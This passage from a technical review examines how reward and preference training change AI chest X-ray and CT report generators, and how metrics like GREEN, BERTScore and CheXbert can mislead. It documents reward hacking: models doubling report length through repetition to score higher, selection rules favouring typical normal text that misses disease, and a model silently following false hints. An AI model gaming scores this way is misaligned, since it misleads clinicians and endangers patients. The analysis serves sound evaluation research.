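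- Length-controlled DPO (LC-DPO) minimizes −log σ(z + α(|w| − |l|)), where |w| and |l| are the lengths of the two reports. When the preferred report is longer, the added term makes the loss smaller from the start, so the pair has less influence on training.
- Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) minimizes (z/β − t)², where t is a fixed target. DPO always gains by widening the margin further, but IPO stops at the target.
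- Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) splits the pairs and treats each report as simply desirable or undesirable.
- Odds-Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) continues SFT on the preferred report and adds a penalty if the rejected one is too probable. It uses the average probability per token, so a report's length has less direct effect.

CheXagent was trained with all five algorithms, and CheXagent-2 only with DPO. In every run, training updated only the language model and left the image encoder fixed.

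### How the choice of settings doubled the length

Each algorithm has settings, such as β in DPO, that control how far the model can move from its starting point. Hein and colleagues tried a few values of each setting and kept the run that scored best on validation images. When they used GREEN to make this choice, the reports became longer. CheXagent's average report grew from 55.8 words to 140.2 under DPO, while the radiologists' reports averaged 58.4. Most of the extra text was repetition, either verbatim or slightly reworded.

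This is length exploitation, and it fits the earlier finding that GREEN's judge gives credit for repeated matches. To counter it, Hein and colleagues defined a length-controlled version of the score:

LC-GREEN = GREEN / max(v, 1),

where v is the candidate's length in words divided by the reference's. They then used LC-GREEN to choose among the same runs. The table gives the average number of words per report.

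| Model and training | Settings chosen by GREEN | Settings chosen by LC-GREEN |
|---|---|---|
| CheXagent, SFT only | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| CheXagent, DPO | 140.2 | 68.7 |
| CheXagent, LC-DPO | 111.5 | 53.5 |
| CheXagent, IPO | 100.2 | 58.0 |
| CheXagent, KTO | 71.3 | 55.9 |
| CheXagent, ORPO | 63.1 | 63.1 |
| CheXagent-2, SFT only | 46.8 | 46.8 |
| CheXagent-2, DPO | 60.9 | 54.7 |

Both columns come from the same pairs and the same training runs. For DPO, the choice was among only three finished models, each with a different value of β, and it determined whether reports ran to 69 words or 140. Even LC-DPO, which is designed to limit length, produced reports twice as long as the original ones, because its weaker length penalty scored higher on GREEN. A developer can therefore exploit a score's weakness just by using the score to decide which model to keep.

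The difference in length within the pairs doesn't predict well how much the reports grew. CheXagent's preferred reports were only 3.6 words longer than the rejected ones. For CheXagent-2 the difference was 8.8 words, yet its reports grew by only 14 words and ended close to the radiologists' average. Hein and colleagues suggest that CheXagent-2's reports were initially too short, so the extra words brought them closer to the references.

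LC-GREEN removes most of the benefit of padding. Candidate A from the worked example has 20 words against the reference's 22, and it scores 0.75 although it misses the effusion. Repeating its three normal sentences would make it 35 words long and could raise GREEN to 0.86, but LC-GREEN would be 0.86/1.59, or 0.54. A short draft can still gain from padding until it is as long as the reference. LC-GREEN also penalizes accurate detail, because a candidate twice as long as the reference can't score above 0.5, even if every extra sentence describes something visible that the radiologist left out.

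Hein and colleagues used LC-GREEN only to choose settings, because they lacked the computing power to build new pairs and train again, so their results don't show how a model trained on LC-GREEN would behave.

Controlling for length also shrinks the measured improvement. On 208 reports from CheXpert Plus, which CheXagent's preference training had not used, DPO with GREEN pairs raised GREEN by 30% but the length-controlled score, LC-GREEN, by only 10%. KTO raised them by 37% and 31%, so the gap depends heavily on the algorithm.

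### GREEN pairs against BERTScore pairs

A model trained on GREEN should score well on it, so Hein and colleagues also compared the models on CheXbert F1. The table gives the mean of the four usual versions of that score (micro and macro averages, each over 5 and 14 labels) on MIMIC-CXR.

| Model and training | GREEN pairs | BERTScore pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CheXagent, SFT only | 47.9 | 47.9 |
| CheXagent, DPO | 51.4 | 53.7 |
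| CheXagent, LC-DPO | 48.1 | 53.0 |
| CheXagent, IPO | 49.3 | 53.8 |
| CheXagent, KTO | 51.7 | 54.6 |
| CheXagent, ORPO | 51.5 | 53.1 |
| CheXagent-2, SFT only | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| CheXagent-2, DPO | 56.4 | 55.0 |

Training CheXagent on BERTScore pairs gave better disease labels than training it on GREEN pairs, with every algorithm. Hein and colleagues had not expected this and suggest that the models had over-optimized GREEN. Another possible explanation is that the BERTScore pairs differed more in disease F1. But this was also true of CheXagent-2's pairs, and BERTScore did not improve that model's average disease-label score.

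Each result comes from a single training run. The paper's confidence intervals reflect the choice of test patients but not the variation between runs, so the 1.4-point gap for CheXagent-2 could easily be noise. The CheXagent result is more convincing because it held for five algorithms, although all five learned from the same two sets of pairs.

The most informative run is LC-DPO with GREEN pairs. GREEN rose by 29% and LC-GREEN by 32%, so padding can't explain the gain, yet the average disease F1 barely moved, from 47.9 to 48.1. We can't tell from the automatic scores whether the reports became more accurate about location or severity, which CheXbert ignores, or repeated more of the radiologists' usual normal statements.

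### Why better disease labels are weak evidence

Hein and colleagues call CheXbert scores a "silver standard", meaning an inexpensive approximation of radiologists' judgement. The term overstates the quality of the scores, which ignore the side and size of a finding and are affected by every omission in the reference report. Their detailed results give further reasons for caution.

An average can hide a serious loss. After training on BERTScore pairs, CheXagent-2's micro F1 over 14 labels rose from 57.8 to 59.7 on a 0-to-100 scale, but its F1 fell for pneumonia (28.4 to 6.6), consolidation (23.5 to 12.7) and atelectasis (54.3 to 47.8). Increases for support devices (81.5 to 85.3), effusion (72.0 to 74.9) and cardiomegaly (67.2 to 70.3) outweighed these losses. With an F1 of 6.6, the model either hardly ever mentions pneumonia or is nearly always wrong when it does. Some of the fall could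 come from a change in phrasing, if the model stopped writing cautious sentences that the labeller counts as positive. Either way, a doctor who wants to know about pneumonia would be worse off with the model that has the better overall score.

The way the models generated their test reports may also explain part of the gain. CheXagent sampled each word according to its probability, while CheXagent-2 always took the most probable word. Suppose CheXagent gives an effusion a 70% probability, and that probability is accurate. If it states the effusion in 70% of its drafts, it will be correct 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. If training makes it state the effusion every time, it will be correct 70% of the time, even though it has learned nothing new about the image. CheXagent's average disease F1 rose by up to 14%, and CheXagent-2's by at most 2.4%, which fits this explanation. Testing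 it would require running the original CheXagent so that it always took the most probable word, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

Results on other tasks suggest that the models didn't get better at reading images. Hein and colleagues tested them on six, including identifying diseases and answering questions about an X-ray. CheXagent averaged 76.0% before preference training and between 75.4% and 76.2% afterwards, while CheXagent-2 stayed at 82.2%. Hein and colleagues present this as a good result, because training on reports did no harm elsewhere. Together with the fixed image encoder, it also suggests that the models learned to use information they already extracted in a different way. That can still improve a report, and better report writing doesn't necessarily lead to better answers to questions.

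Only a reader who sees the image can tell whether the reports contain fewer errors. A board-certified radiologist with access to the X-rays and reference reports marked correct and incorrect statements in 18 reports, six for each of three patients. For one patient, CheXagent-2 had missed small effusions on both sides and wrongly called the rest of the lungs clear. After DPO, it reported the effusions and no longer made the false statement. The versions trained on GREEN pairs made no direct errors in the three cases, while those trained on BERTScore pairs made some. For CheXagent, CheXbert scores ranked these versions in the opposite order.

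Three hand-picked cases can't decide the matter. In one of them, the X-ray was normal. CheXagent-2 reported an opacity that wasn't there, while its GREEN-trained version correctly described everything as normal, but a template for a normal report would have done so too. The GREEN-trained version's report also repeated, in different words, that there was no pneumothorax and no effusion, so the length control had not removed all repetition. Hein and colleagues say that a complete evaluation would need a larger study with radiologists.

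### A CT model trained on GREEN

Li, Qin and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to CT in *μ² Tokenizer*. They built a small model of about one billion parameters for three-dimensional scans. After SFT, they had it write many reports, scored these against the radiologists' reports with GREEN, and used the scores to form pairs for DPO.

| Dataset | GREEN after SFT | GREEN after DPO | ROUGE-1 after SFT | ROUGE-1 after DPO |
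|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT-RATE | 0.384 | 0.429 | 0.517 | 0.539 |
| AMOS-MM | 0.339 | 0.400 | 0.421 | 0.459 |
| AbdomenAtlas | 0.281 | 0.346 | 0.529 | 0.567 |

GREEN scores rose by 12–23%, and Li and colleagues conclude that the reports became more accurate and clinically relevant. The evidence is weak, because GREEN was both the training signal and the main test. They give no report lengths or disease scores, and no radiologist compared the reports before and after DPO. Given the CheXalign results, report length should be checked first, since repetition could account for a good deal of a gain this size.

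GREEN also correlated only weakly with radiologists' error counts on the CT reports in MetricEval-BodyCT. On CT-RATE, a model can gain matches by learning the stock sentences that describe normal findings. The largest gain came on AbdomenAtlas, where a program drafted the reference reports and 12 radiologists revised them, so the reports' wording is probably more regular and easier to imitate.

### Distances between sentences as a reward

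A judge can be much simpler than GREEN. Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2026), in *SDR*, split each report into sentences and used a fixed language model to turn every sentence into a vector. SDR stands for set-distance rewards, because the method treats a report as a set of sentences in no particular order. The distance between two sentences is

d = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2,

which runs from 0 for vectors that point the same way to 1 for opposite ones. To compare two reports, the Chamfer distance finds the nearest reference sentence for each candidate sentence and averages these distances. It then does the same from the reference to the candidate, and takes the mean of the two averages. The Hausdorff distance instead uses only the largest of all these nearest-sentence distances, so one unmatched sentence decides the result.

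The Chamfer distance has a weakness similar to GREEN's. Three of candidate A's four sentences match the reference exactly, and the false sentence about the effusion is a distance d from its nearest match. Both averages are then d/4, so the Chamfer distance is 0.25d. If the candidate repeats its three correct sentences, the first average falls to d/7 and the Chamfer distance to 0.20d, unless the software removes duplicates. The Hausdorff distance is d with or without the repetition. Both distances are probably small for candidate C, because the vectors for a left and a right effusion are likely to be close.

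Gulluk and colleagues trained three general models with GRPO after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), using each distance as a reward. The models wrote eight drafts per image and received a second reward for using the correct format. The table shows the average results of the three models on MIMIC-CXR findings sections.

| Reward | BERTScore | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 0.316 | 0.202 | 0.495 |
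| Exact match | 0.287 | 0.172 | 0.473 |
| Chamfer | 0.333 | 0.218 | 0.498 |
| Hausdorff | 0.336 | 0.219 | 0.515 |

Training with Hausdorff, the stricter distance, improved all three scores, by 4% for disease labels and by 6% to 8% for the others. Chamfer left the disease labels almost unchanged. In the smallest model, Qwen3-VL-2B, Chamfer training brought reports closer to the references in general meaning, raising BERTScore on both datasets. But the reports matched fewer of the references' clinical terms, and RadGraph F1 fell from 0.198 to 0.191 on MIMIC-CXR and from 0.247 to 0.224 on ReXGradient.

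### Picking a draft without looking at the image

A developer can also use best-of-N selection, which means having the model write several drafts and keeping the best one, without changing the model itself. In clinical use there is no reference report, so the selection needs another criterion. Gulluk and colleagues chose the draft whose sentences were closest to those in ordinary training reports.

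Each model generated five draft reports for each of 1,000 test images from ReXGradient. A selection rule then kept the draft closest to a set of 5,000 randomly chosen training reports. One version of the rule uses the distance to the nearest training report, another the average distance to all 5,000, and a third the average distance to the few nearest. The rule doesn't use the patient's image, which influences only what the drafts contain.

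The paper's main result is an average gain of 16.4% on BERTScore over a randomly chosen draft. That figure matches the average for three commercial models (Mistral-Small, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o mini), each with two prompts. The average over all 13 combinations of model and prompt in the same table is 12.0%. Each gain also comes from whichever version of the rule scored best on the test reports, which makes the results somewhat optimistic. Any single version applied to all 13 combinations still improved BERTScore by 8% to 13% on average, so picking the best version isn't the main source of the gain.

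The percentages look large partly because the starting values are small. For the six results behind the 16.4%, the average BERTScore rose by about 0.04, from about 0.24 to about 0.27.

### What the gain says about accuracy

A rule that favours typical text can raise the average score while missing more disease. Suppose 20 of 100 patients have an effusion. A model reports an effusion in 60% of its drafts for those patients and in 20% for the other 80. The next table compares three ways of choosing one of five independent drafts. The second assumes that a draft without an effusion is always more typical, so the chosen draft reports an effusion only if all five do.

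| Choice | Effusions found (of 20) | False effusions (of 80) | Patients classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draft | 12.0 | 16.0 | 76.0 |
| Most typical draft | 1.6 | 0.03 | 81.5 |
| Majority of the five drafts | 13.7 | 4.6 | 89.0 |

Choosing the most typical draft classifies more patients correctly than choosing at random, but it finds fewer than two of the 20 effusions. A majority vote finds the most effusions and classifies the most patients correctly, although it reports a few more false effusions than the most typical draft. It does better because it uses how often the model detected an effusion in each patient's image. The example is deliberately extreme, since real drafts differ in many ways and an effusion is a common finding.

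Gulluk and colleagues' results by patient type show a milder version of the same pattern. The table gives the average gain over a random draft across all 13 combinations, using the Chamfer distance to the nearest few training reports.

| Patients | Number | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abnormal finding | 504 | +13.9% | +13.1% | +13.3% |
| One finding | 206 | +11.3% | +5.4% | +9.5% |
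| Several findings | 290 | +7.8% | +1.2% | +1.6% |

The gain is largest for patients with nothing wrong, who make up half the test set, and nearly disappears for the sickest patients. The sickest patients' 7.8% gain in BERTScore is an absolute change of about 0.01 or less, because their score starts so low. Their RadGraph F1 didn't fall on average, so there is no sign that the rule made their reports much worse. These scores can't show whether the rule removed equal numbers of true and false findings.

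In one of the paper's examples, a trained model wrote ten drafts for a normal X-ray, and the rule kept one whose findings section was identical to the radiologist's. Among the rejected drafts, one reported an enlarged heart and an implanted catheter, and two described umbilical catheters, which doctors place in newborn babies. The chosen draft's distance from the training reports was almost zero, so it must have shared sentences word for word with one of them. The rule picked the right report because the X-ray was normal and normal reports are the most common kind. The large differences between the drafts also suggest that the image had little influence on what the model wrote.

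There is a reasonable case for a filter like this, because general models do invent strange findings and a draft unlike any of 5,000 real reports is probably wrong. In another example, from a patient with an enlarged heart and congested lungs, the rule rejected a draft that reported air under the skin and kept one that described fluid in the lungs. But if a patient really had air under the skin, the rule could reject the correct draft for the same reason.

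The disease scores are also inconclusive. Across the six results behind the 16.4%, CheXbert F1 rose by about 7% on average, but one model with one prompt gained 18.5%, while the other five results rose by 2% to 8%. GPT-4o mini, which the team gave no example reports and did not train on chest X-rays, scored 0.695 on this measure. That is about as high as the team's own fine-tuned models, although its RadGraph F1 was only about a third of theirs. A model can therefore probably earn much of its score on this version of CheXbert F1 from reports on normal patients.

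Selection made almost no difference for the model trained on the Chamfer distance. Its BERTScore was 0.351 with or without selection, presumably because training had already made its drafts for each image very similar.

Gulluk and colleagues also applied the rule before the drafts were finished, to save computing time. With five drafts, they discarded three after the second sentence and one more after the third. This cut the amount of generated text by 42% to 61% and gave almost the same scores as judging complete reports. Much of the benefit therefore comes from choosing drafts with typical opening sentences. An abnormality that a draft would have mentioned in its fourth sentence has no effect on whether the draft is kept.

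### Leaderboards as selection

Public rankings apply the same kind of selection to whole systems. Developers compare many versions of a model, submit the best one, and build their next system on methods that did well. This can move the field toward systems that score well on the leaderboard, even if no model is trained on its scores.

CheXalign shows how much a final round of training can change a ranking. Hein and colleagues compared CheXagent's average CheXbert F1 with published results for seven other models. Before preference training, CheXagent scored below all of them except GPT-4V, a general model from OpenAI. After KTO on BERTScore pairs, it scored highest, at 54.6 against 52.3 for MAIRA-2, the next best. The training left its image encoder unchanged. The comparison isn't fully controlled, since the other results come from different papers and MAIRA-2 also receives the patient's earlier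 report. CheXagent's results on the six other tasks hardly changed, though a reader of the ranking would naturally conclude that it had become better at interpreting X-rays.

A hidden test set gives only partial protection. Developers can't train on ReXrank's private studies, and because these come from many sites, learning one hospital's stock sentences helps less. But developers can still use public data to tune a system towards typical phrasing, a suitable length and a preference for common findings, all of which carry over between hospitals. ReXrank's scores also all compare the generated report with the radiologist's, so a system that does well on several of them may only have learned what such comparisons have in common.

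## What finished systems write

Leaderboards compare systems with one another, so they don't show whether any system does better than a report written without the image. *RadMatch* tested 10 chest X-ray models and 13 CT models on seven public test sets and compared each with such a report, a normal template built from the most common normal wording in the training reports. Radiologists often start from a template like this, so a draft with more errors than the template may not save them any work.

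### Chest X-ray models against the template

The audit adds up two kinds of significant error: findings that a draft misses or contradicts, and claims that the reference doesn't support or that the draft misstates. On MIMIC-CXR, the template makes 2.53 errors per report, nearly all of them missed findings. The table shows the template and six of the ten models. Some totals differ from the sum by 0.01 because of rounding.

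| Report | Missed | Unsupported | Total | Misses avoided | Unsupported claims added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent-2 | 1.45 | 0.63 | 2.08 | 1.03 | 0.58 |
| CheXOne | 1.48 | 0.78 | 2.27 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| MAIRA-2 | 1.65 | 0.63 | 2.28 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Normal template | 2.48 | 0.05 | 2.53 | – | – |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 1.78 | 0.84 | 2.62 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| RGRG | 1.75 | 1.01 | 2.76 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
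| MedGemma 27B | 2.09 | 1.22 | 3.31 | 0.39 | 1.17 |

A model beats the template only if the misses it avoids outnumber the unsupported claims it adds. CheXagent-2 does, avoiding about one miss per report and adding about 0.6 unsupported claims. MedGemma 27B also finds abnormalities that the template misses, but adds three unsupported claims for each miss it avoids. Three of the ten models beat the template, and the other seven are statistically worse.

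Scoring better than the template is fairly good evidence that a model uses information about the patient. When a metric simply counts errors, stating the same abnormality in every report improves the score only if more than half of the reference reports contain it, and few abnormalities are that common. But the information may not come from the image, because some of the models also receive the reason for the examination.

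The other two X-ray collections are less informative. On IU X-ray, where most patients are healthy, the template averages only 0.38 errors per report, and no model does statistically better. On CheXpert Plus, the same three models beat the template, but the test set has only 62 studies.

### CT models against the template

CT models did much worse. Of 41 runs, each testing one model on one dataset, two beat the template, one was level with it and 38 were statistically worse. The table also gives the score of an empty report, which omits every finding but contains no false ones.

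| Dataset | Normal template | Empty report | Best model | Runs better / level / worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT-RATE (chest) | 2.11 | 2.09 | 1.67 (NV-Reason-CT) | 2 / 0 / 9 |
| CTRG-Chest | 2.39 | 2.39 | 2.63 (CT-CHAT) | 0 / 0 / 10 |
| Merlin-CT (abdomen) | 5.34 | 5.40 | 5.38 (nnFoundationViT) | 0 / 1 / 9 |
| AMOS-MM (abdomen and pelvis) | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.79 (NV-Reason-CT) | 0 / 0 / 10 |

The template is a low standard, since it does about as well as writing nothing. The models do worse because they recover at most 38% of the significant findings and add 0.4 to 3.2 unsupported significant claims per report.

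Unfamiliar data partly explains why most runs were worse than the template. All 27 runs on datasets the model had not trained on were worse, but so were 11 of the 14 runs on familiar datasets. The two HoloCT models had trained on 315 of the 399 AMOS-MM studies in the test and still made 3.49 and 3.65 errors per report, compared with 2.41 for the template.

The result also depends on treating a miss and an unsupported claim as equally bad. A hospital might prefer false alarms to missed disease, so *RadMatch* repeats the comparison with other weights. Seven of the 41 runs beat the template if an unsupported claim counts half as much as a miss. If it counts a quarter as much, 13 do. Seven other runs would lose at any weight, because they miss at least as much as the template and add unsupported claims.

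Most of the usual scores would not have revealed this problem. On CT-RATE, the fixed template ranks first among the 12 sources of reports by ROUGE-L, BERTScore, RadGraph F1, RadCliQ and GREEN, ahead of NV-Reason-CT, which leaves the fewest significant errors. NV-Reason-CT's ROUGE-L is 0.250, against 0.448 for the template. The template ranks last by disease-label F1, because that score gives no credit for correct statements that something is normal.

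### Claims that hardly depend on the scan

Some unsupported claims seem to be default wording. On CT-RATE, CT-CHAT reports atelectasis in 57% of the studies whose reference report mentions it and in 49% of those whose reference report doesn't. NV-Reason-CT reports it less often than CT-CHAT in the first group and far less often in the second.

| Model and finding | Stated when the reference reports it | Stated when it doesn't | AUC |
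|---|---|---|---|
| CT-CHAT, atelectasis | 57% | 49% | 0.54 |
| CT-CHAT, emphysema | 65% | 58% | 0.54 |
| CT-CHAT, nodules | 64% | 60% | 0.52 |
| NV-Reason-CT, atelectasis | 47% | 11% | 0.68 |

The last column applies the earlier formula for a yes-or-no label to the other two columns, and a value of 0.5 is chance. CT-CHAT's statements about atelectasis give almost no information about which patients have it, although it would look like the better detector if judged by recall alone.

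Merlin, a model for abdominal CT, reports a hysterectomy (surgical removal of the uterus) in 84% of the Merlin-CT studies. The rate is 86% among patients whose reference report describes a prostate, and who are therefore male.

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word, could produce a habit like this. Suppose a quarter of the training reports mention a hysterectomy in nearly the same words, while the rest describe the pelvis in many different ways, each used in at most a tenth of the reports. The hysterectomy sentence is then the most probable wording, although it is false for most patients. A model that has learned little from the image could write it almost every time. The developers didn't test this explanation, but it shows that such a habit can arise without a training reward.

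Merlin's score also depends heavily on one rule in the audit. RadMatch treats the removal of any organ as significant, even if the operation was long ago and had no complications. Claims that an organ has been removed make up over 90% of Merlin's 1.52 unsupported significant claims per report. If RadMatch counted them as trivial, Merlin's total would fall from 6.50 to about 5.1, slightly below the template's 5.34. Merlin still wouldn't be useful for reading scans, since it recovers under 8% of the significant findings.

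Text in the prompt can also override the scan. Roschewitz and colleagues gave CT-CHAT 1,000 CT-RATE studies with a hint about one abnormality, such as "I think the scan shows arterial wall calcification". When the hint was false and CT-CHAT had originally been right about that abnormality, it kept the correct answer only 58.9% of the time. Its output never mentioned that the hint had influenced the report.

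### Findings the radiologist may have left out

An unsupported claim may be true, because radiologists leave out real findings. So RadMatch's developers calculated, for each dataset, what share of the best CT model's unsupported claims would have to be acceptable for it to match the template. On AMOS-MM, NV-Reason-CT makes 0.38 more errors per report than the template. It makes 0.55 unsupported claims per report, so 69% of those would have to stop counting as errors. The figure is 43% on CTRG-Chest and 3% on Merlin-CT.

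These percentages halve, to about 35% on AMOS-MM and 22% on CTRG-Chest, if the claims are true findings that the reference omitted. Each such claim then counts as one fewer error for the model and one more miss for the template.

The 35% still seems too high for AMOS-MM. Only 17% of NV-Reason-CT's significant claims there match the reference. If 35% of the remaining 83% were also true, then 29% of all its claims would be real findings that the radiologist had omitted, more than the 17% that the radiologist had reported. For CTRG-Chest, the same calculation gives 31% matched and about 15% true but omitted, which is harder to rule out. On Merlin-CT, the best model and the template are so close that a few omissions could determine which ranks higher.

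Omissions could therefore change the result for some of the best models, but they can't explain a reported hysterectomy in a man, and they don't explain why most of the models are so far behind. A radiologist could check the disputed claims against the scans, but the audit doesn't include that step.

### The same report for different patients

A model that ignores the scan may also give many patients the same report. Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*, call this template collapse. They counted identical reports from several CT models on 1,564 CT-RATE cases. The table shows the results, along with macro F1 over 18 abnormalities and recall for the rarest quarter of them.

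| Source | Patients who received its most common report | Different reports needed to cover 80% of patients | ROUGE-L | Macro F1 | Recall, rare findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.8% | 1,204 | – | – | – |
| SAMF | 20.8% | 6 | 0.388 | 0.097 | 0.000 |
| CT-CHAT | 28.9% | 59 | 0.382 | 0.189 | 0.035 |
| HULU-Med | 0.7% | 1,239 | 0.340 | 0.194 | 0.058 |
| Reg2RG | 0.3% | 1,179 | 0.245 | 0.185 | 0.088 |
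| CLarGen | 1.8% | 780 | 0.298 | 0.486 | 0.628 |

SAMF gave 80% of the patients one of six reports, and it had the highest ROUGE-L score. Its most common report describes a normal chest, as does CT-CHAT's. Fluid around the heart was present in 112 of the scans, but SAMF never mentioned it and CT-CHAT mentioned it once.

Varied wording doesn't guarantee better detection. HULU-Med and Reg2RG repeated whole reports no more often than radiologists did, yet their F1 scores were about the same as CT-CHAT's. Counting duplicates can reveal a model that keeps repeating the same reports, but it would miss one that describes every chest as normal in different words.

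The results for CT-CHAT are hard to reconcile with RadMatch's. In one audit, the model reports atelectasis in about half of all patients, and in the other it finds only 21% of even the most common abnormalities. Both audits used the CT-RATE validation data, so the difference probably comes from the prompt, the model version or the decoding settings. The reports depend too little on the scan in both audits, but whether the model invents or omits findings seems to depend on how it is run.

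CLarGen, which Maye-Lasserre and colleagues built to prevent the collapse, first runs a disease detector and finds reports with similar diseases. MedGemma then writes the report from both. CLarGen's F1 is more than twice that of any other model in the table, but it makes more errors per scan than a report that calls everything normal. The average scan in the validation set has 3.43 of the 18 abnormalities. CLarGen reports 5.25 and misses 34.4% of the real ones, or about 1.18, so about 2.25 of its findings are right and 3.00 are wrong. That makes 4.18 errors, compared with 3.43 for the all-normal report. A generator that the team fine-tuned on outputs from the same image encoder has an F1 of only 0.240, but it makes about 3.26 errors because it reports far fewer abnormalities.

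The error count weights all 18 labels equally, so it doesn't show which system is safer. Finding 60% of rare abnormalities may well be worth some false alarms. But the F1 alone doesn't show that CLarGen gets its higher recall by reporting many more abnormalities, including about three false ones per scan.

### Studies in which radiologists read the reports

Radiologists who see the image can judge a draft without assuming the original report is correct. The largest study covered here tested MAIRA-X, a chest X-ray system that Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic trained on data from 3.1 million examinations. In *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*, Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists review original and generated reports for 600 X-ray studies without knowing which were which. Three radiologists rated each report.

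| Share of reports with | Original | MAIRA-X |
|---|---|---|
| A critical error | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| At least one omitted finding | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| At least one sentence that needs correction | 11.0% | 12.3% |
| No changes needed | 84.5% | 79.4% |

MAIRA-X's reports are close to the originals, although the differences in critical errors and in reports needing no changes are statistically significant. The gap is largest for omissions. The two kinds of report are much closer on sentences that need correction, a category that includes invented findings, wrong locations and other mistakes. Good X-ray systems may therefore have more trouble with omitted findings than with invented ones, unlike most of the CT models in the RadMatch audit.

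The originals' 8.0% omission rate isn't directly comparable with the larger gaps that Kobayashi and colleagues found, such as the 44% of enlarged hearts that reports left out. Kobayashi and colleagues compared the reports with separate readings of the images, while MAIRA-X's reviewers started from a finished report and decided what it needed. Starting from a plausible report may also make reviewers less likely to notice what is missing, which would make both the originals and the drafts look better than they are.

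*CPVB-RG* (2026) is a smaller study and gives a rougher estimate. Radiologists assessed 135 generated chest X-ray reports and found 60.7% completely correct and another 28.9% correct apart from minor omissions. The study deliberately covered 14 types of finding instead of the usual mix of patients. One radiologist assessed the reports and two others reviewed that assessment, so their judgements weren't independent.

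In *TransXplainRRG* (2026), radiologists found that generated reports missed masses and nodules, gave wrong locations, listed tubes incompletely and included a few findings that the reference didn't support. When a second radiologist also rated the risk posed by the reports, the weighted kappa between the two was 0.446, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That much disagreement could easily hide a difference between two systems.

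Other reader studies measure how useful a draft is. *A Vision-Language Foundation Model to Enhance Efficiency of Chest X-ray Interpretation* (2024) tested CheXagent with eight radiologists. The senior radiologists rated how well drafts addressed the reason for the examination. Trainees' drafts averaged 5.63 and CheXagent's averaged 4.56. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the standard deviations were above 5, so a study of this size could have missed a real difference.

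*Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes a model trained with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning (GRPO), with rewards based on lists of abnormalities. Expert readers who used it were more confident and finished reports faster. Neither result shows that GRPO reduced errors, because a fluent draft can raise a reader's confidence even when it is wrong, and a reader who overlooks an error will also finish sooner.

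### Separating the effect of the reward

None of these audits shows that rewards cause models to invent findings. Gundersen and colleagues say that CheXagent, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma were trained with supervised learning. If that holds for the versions in the RadMatch audit, the best and worst models on MIMIC-CXR were both trained without a report-level reward. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues say that CT-CHAT was trained to predict the next word, and suspect that this kind of training causes template collapse when data are scarce and most findings are absent.

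Stock reports and habitual claims can therefore arise before any reinforcement learning. If a model already describes most chests as normal, or mentions atelectasis in half of them, many of the drafts that GRPO scores will do the same. Comparing different companies' models can't show whether the reward then strengthens or weakens the habit, because the models also differ in size, image encoder, training data and decoding.

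A fair test would compare the same model before and after reward training. Gundersen and colleagues compared RadVLM with and without GRPO, but they used automatic scores. Roschewitz and colleagues trained RadAgent, a system that revises CT-CHAT's drafts with the help of other tools. Even without reinforcement learning, RadAgent had a higher macro F1 than CT-CHAT, so access to the tools accounts for part of the gain. Reinforcement learning raised the score further, but this gain was also measured by disease-label F1. Hein and colleagues had a radiologist mark errors before and after preference training, but for only three patients.

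The missing study would have radiologists read both versions' reports alongside the images, without knowing which version produced each report. They would count missed and invented findings separately, because a reward can reduce one while increasing the other. Both versions should use the same decoding method, because decoding alone can change accuracy. A third version with extra SFT instead of reward training would show whether any improvement came from the reward or from more training.

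Such a study is feasible. Suppose the number of invented findings per report has a standard deviation of 0.8 for each version, and the two versions' counts for the same patient have a correlation of 0.5. A study of about 500 patients, fewer than the 600 in the MAIRA-X study, would then have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.1 invented findings per report.

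## Rewards redesigned to penalize invention or consult the image

Several teams have tried to design rewards that are harder to earn with typical text. Some weight errors by severity or correct the model's drafts during training. Others explicitly set the balance between missed and unsupported findings, or require the report to agree with written reasoning. For each design, it matters whether the reward is calculated from the image or only from the reference report, and whether a model could still earn it by writing typical text regardless of the image.

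### Weighting serious diagnoses

Du, Yang and Li (2025), in *RadHiera*, used GRPO to train a three-billion-parameter model that writes both the findings and the impression. A basic reward compares the whole report with the reference for wording and clinical terms. A second reward covers only the impression. An automatic labeller extracts the diseases from the generated and reference impressions, and the reward is

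R = Σ w × (true positive − false negative − false positive),

where the sum covers all diseases and the weight w is larger for serious ones such as pneumothorax.

The weight increases the penalty for an error about a pneumothorax, but it doesn't change when guessing raises the expected score. If the reference contains a disease with probability p, stating it scores w(2p − 1) on average and omitting it scores −wp. Stating it is better whenever p is above one third, whatever the weight. This threshold is lower than the one half for a plain error count because a correct mention both gains a point and avoids losing one.

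A third reward is 1 if every disease in the impression also appears in the findings, and 0 otherwise. It uses neither the image nor the reference. An impression that names no disease always scores 1, and so does a report with the same invented effusion in both sections. A good report can score 0, because an impression is meant to interpret the findings. If the findings describe an opacity and the impression interprets it as pneumonia, the two sections have different labels.

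The table shows the results on MIMIC-CXR. Consistency is the share of reports that pass the third reward's test.

| Rewards | Disease F1 (impression) | RadGraph F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 0.332 | 0.241 | 0.747 |
| Basic | 0.368 | 0.255 | 0.772 |
| Basic and consistency | 0.368 | 0.261 | 0.789 |
| Basic and severity | 0.359 | 0.274 | 0.821 |
| All three | 0.394 | 0.282 | 0.851 |

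Disease F1 rose only when both new rewards were present. The severity reward also improved consistency more than the consistency reward did. Random differences between training runs could explain this odd pattern, and Du and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs. They used only automatic scores, so we don't know whether a radiologist would find fewer serious errors.

### Correcting drafts during training

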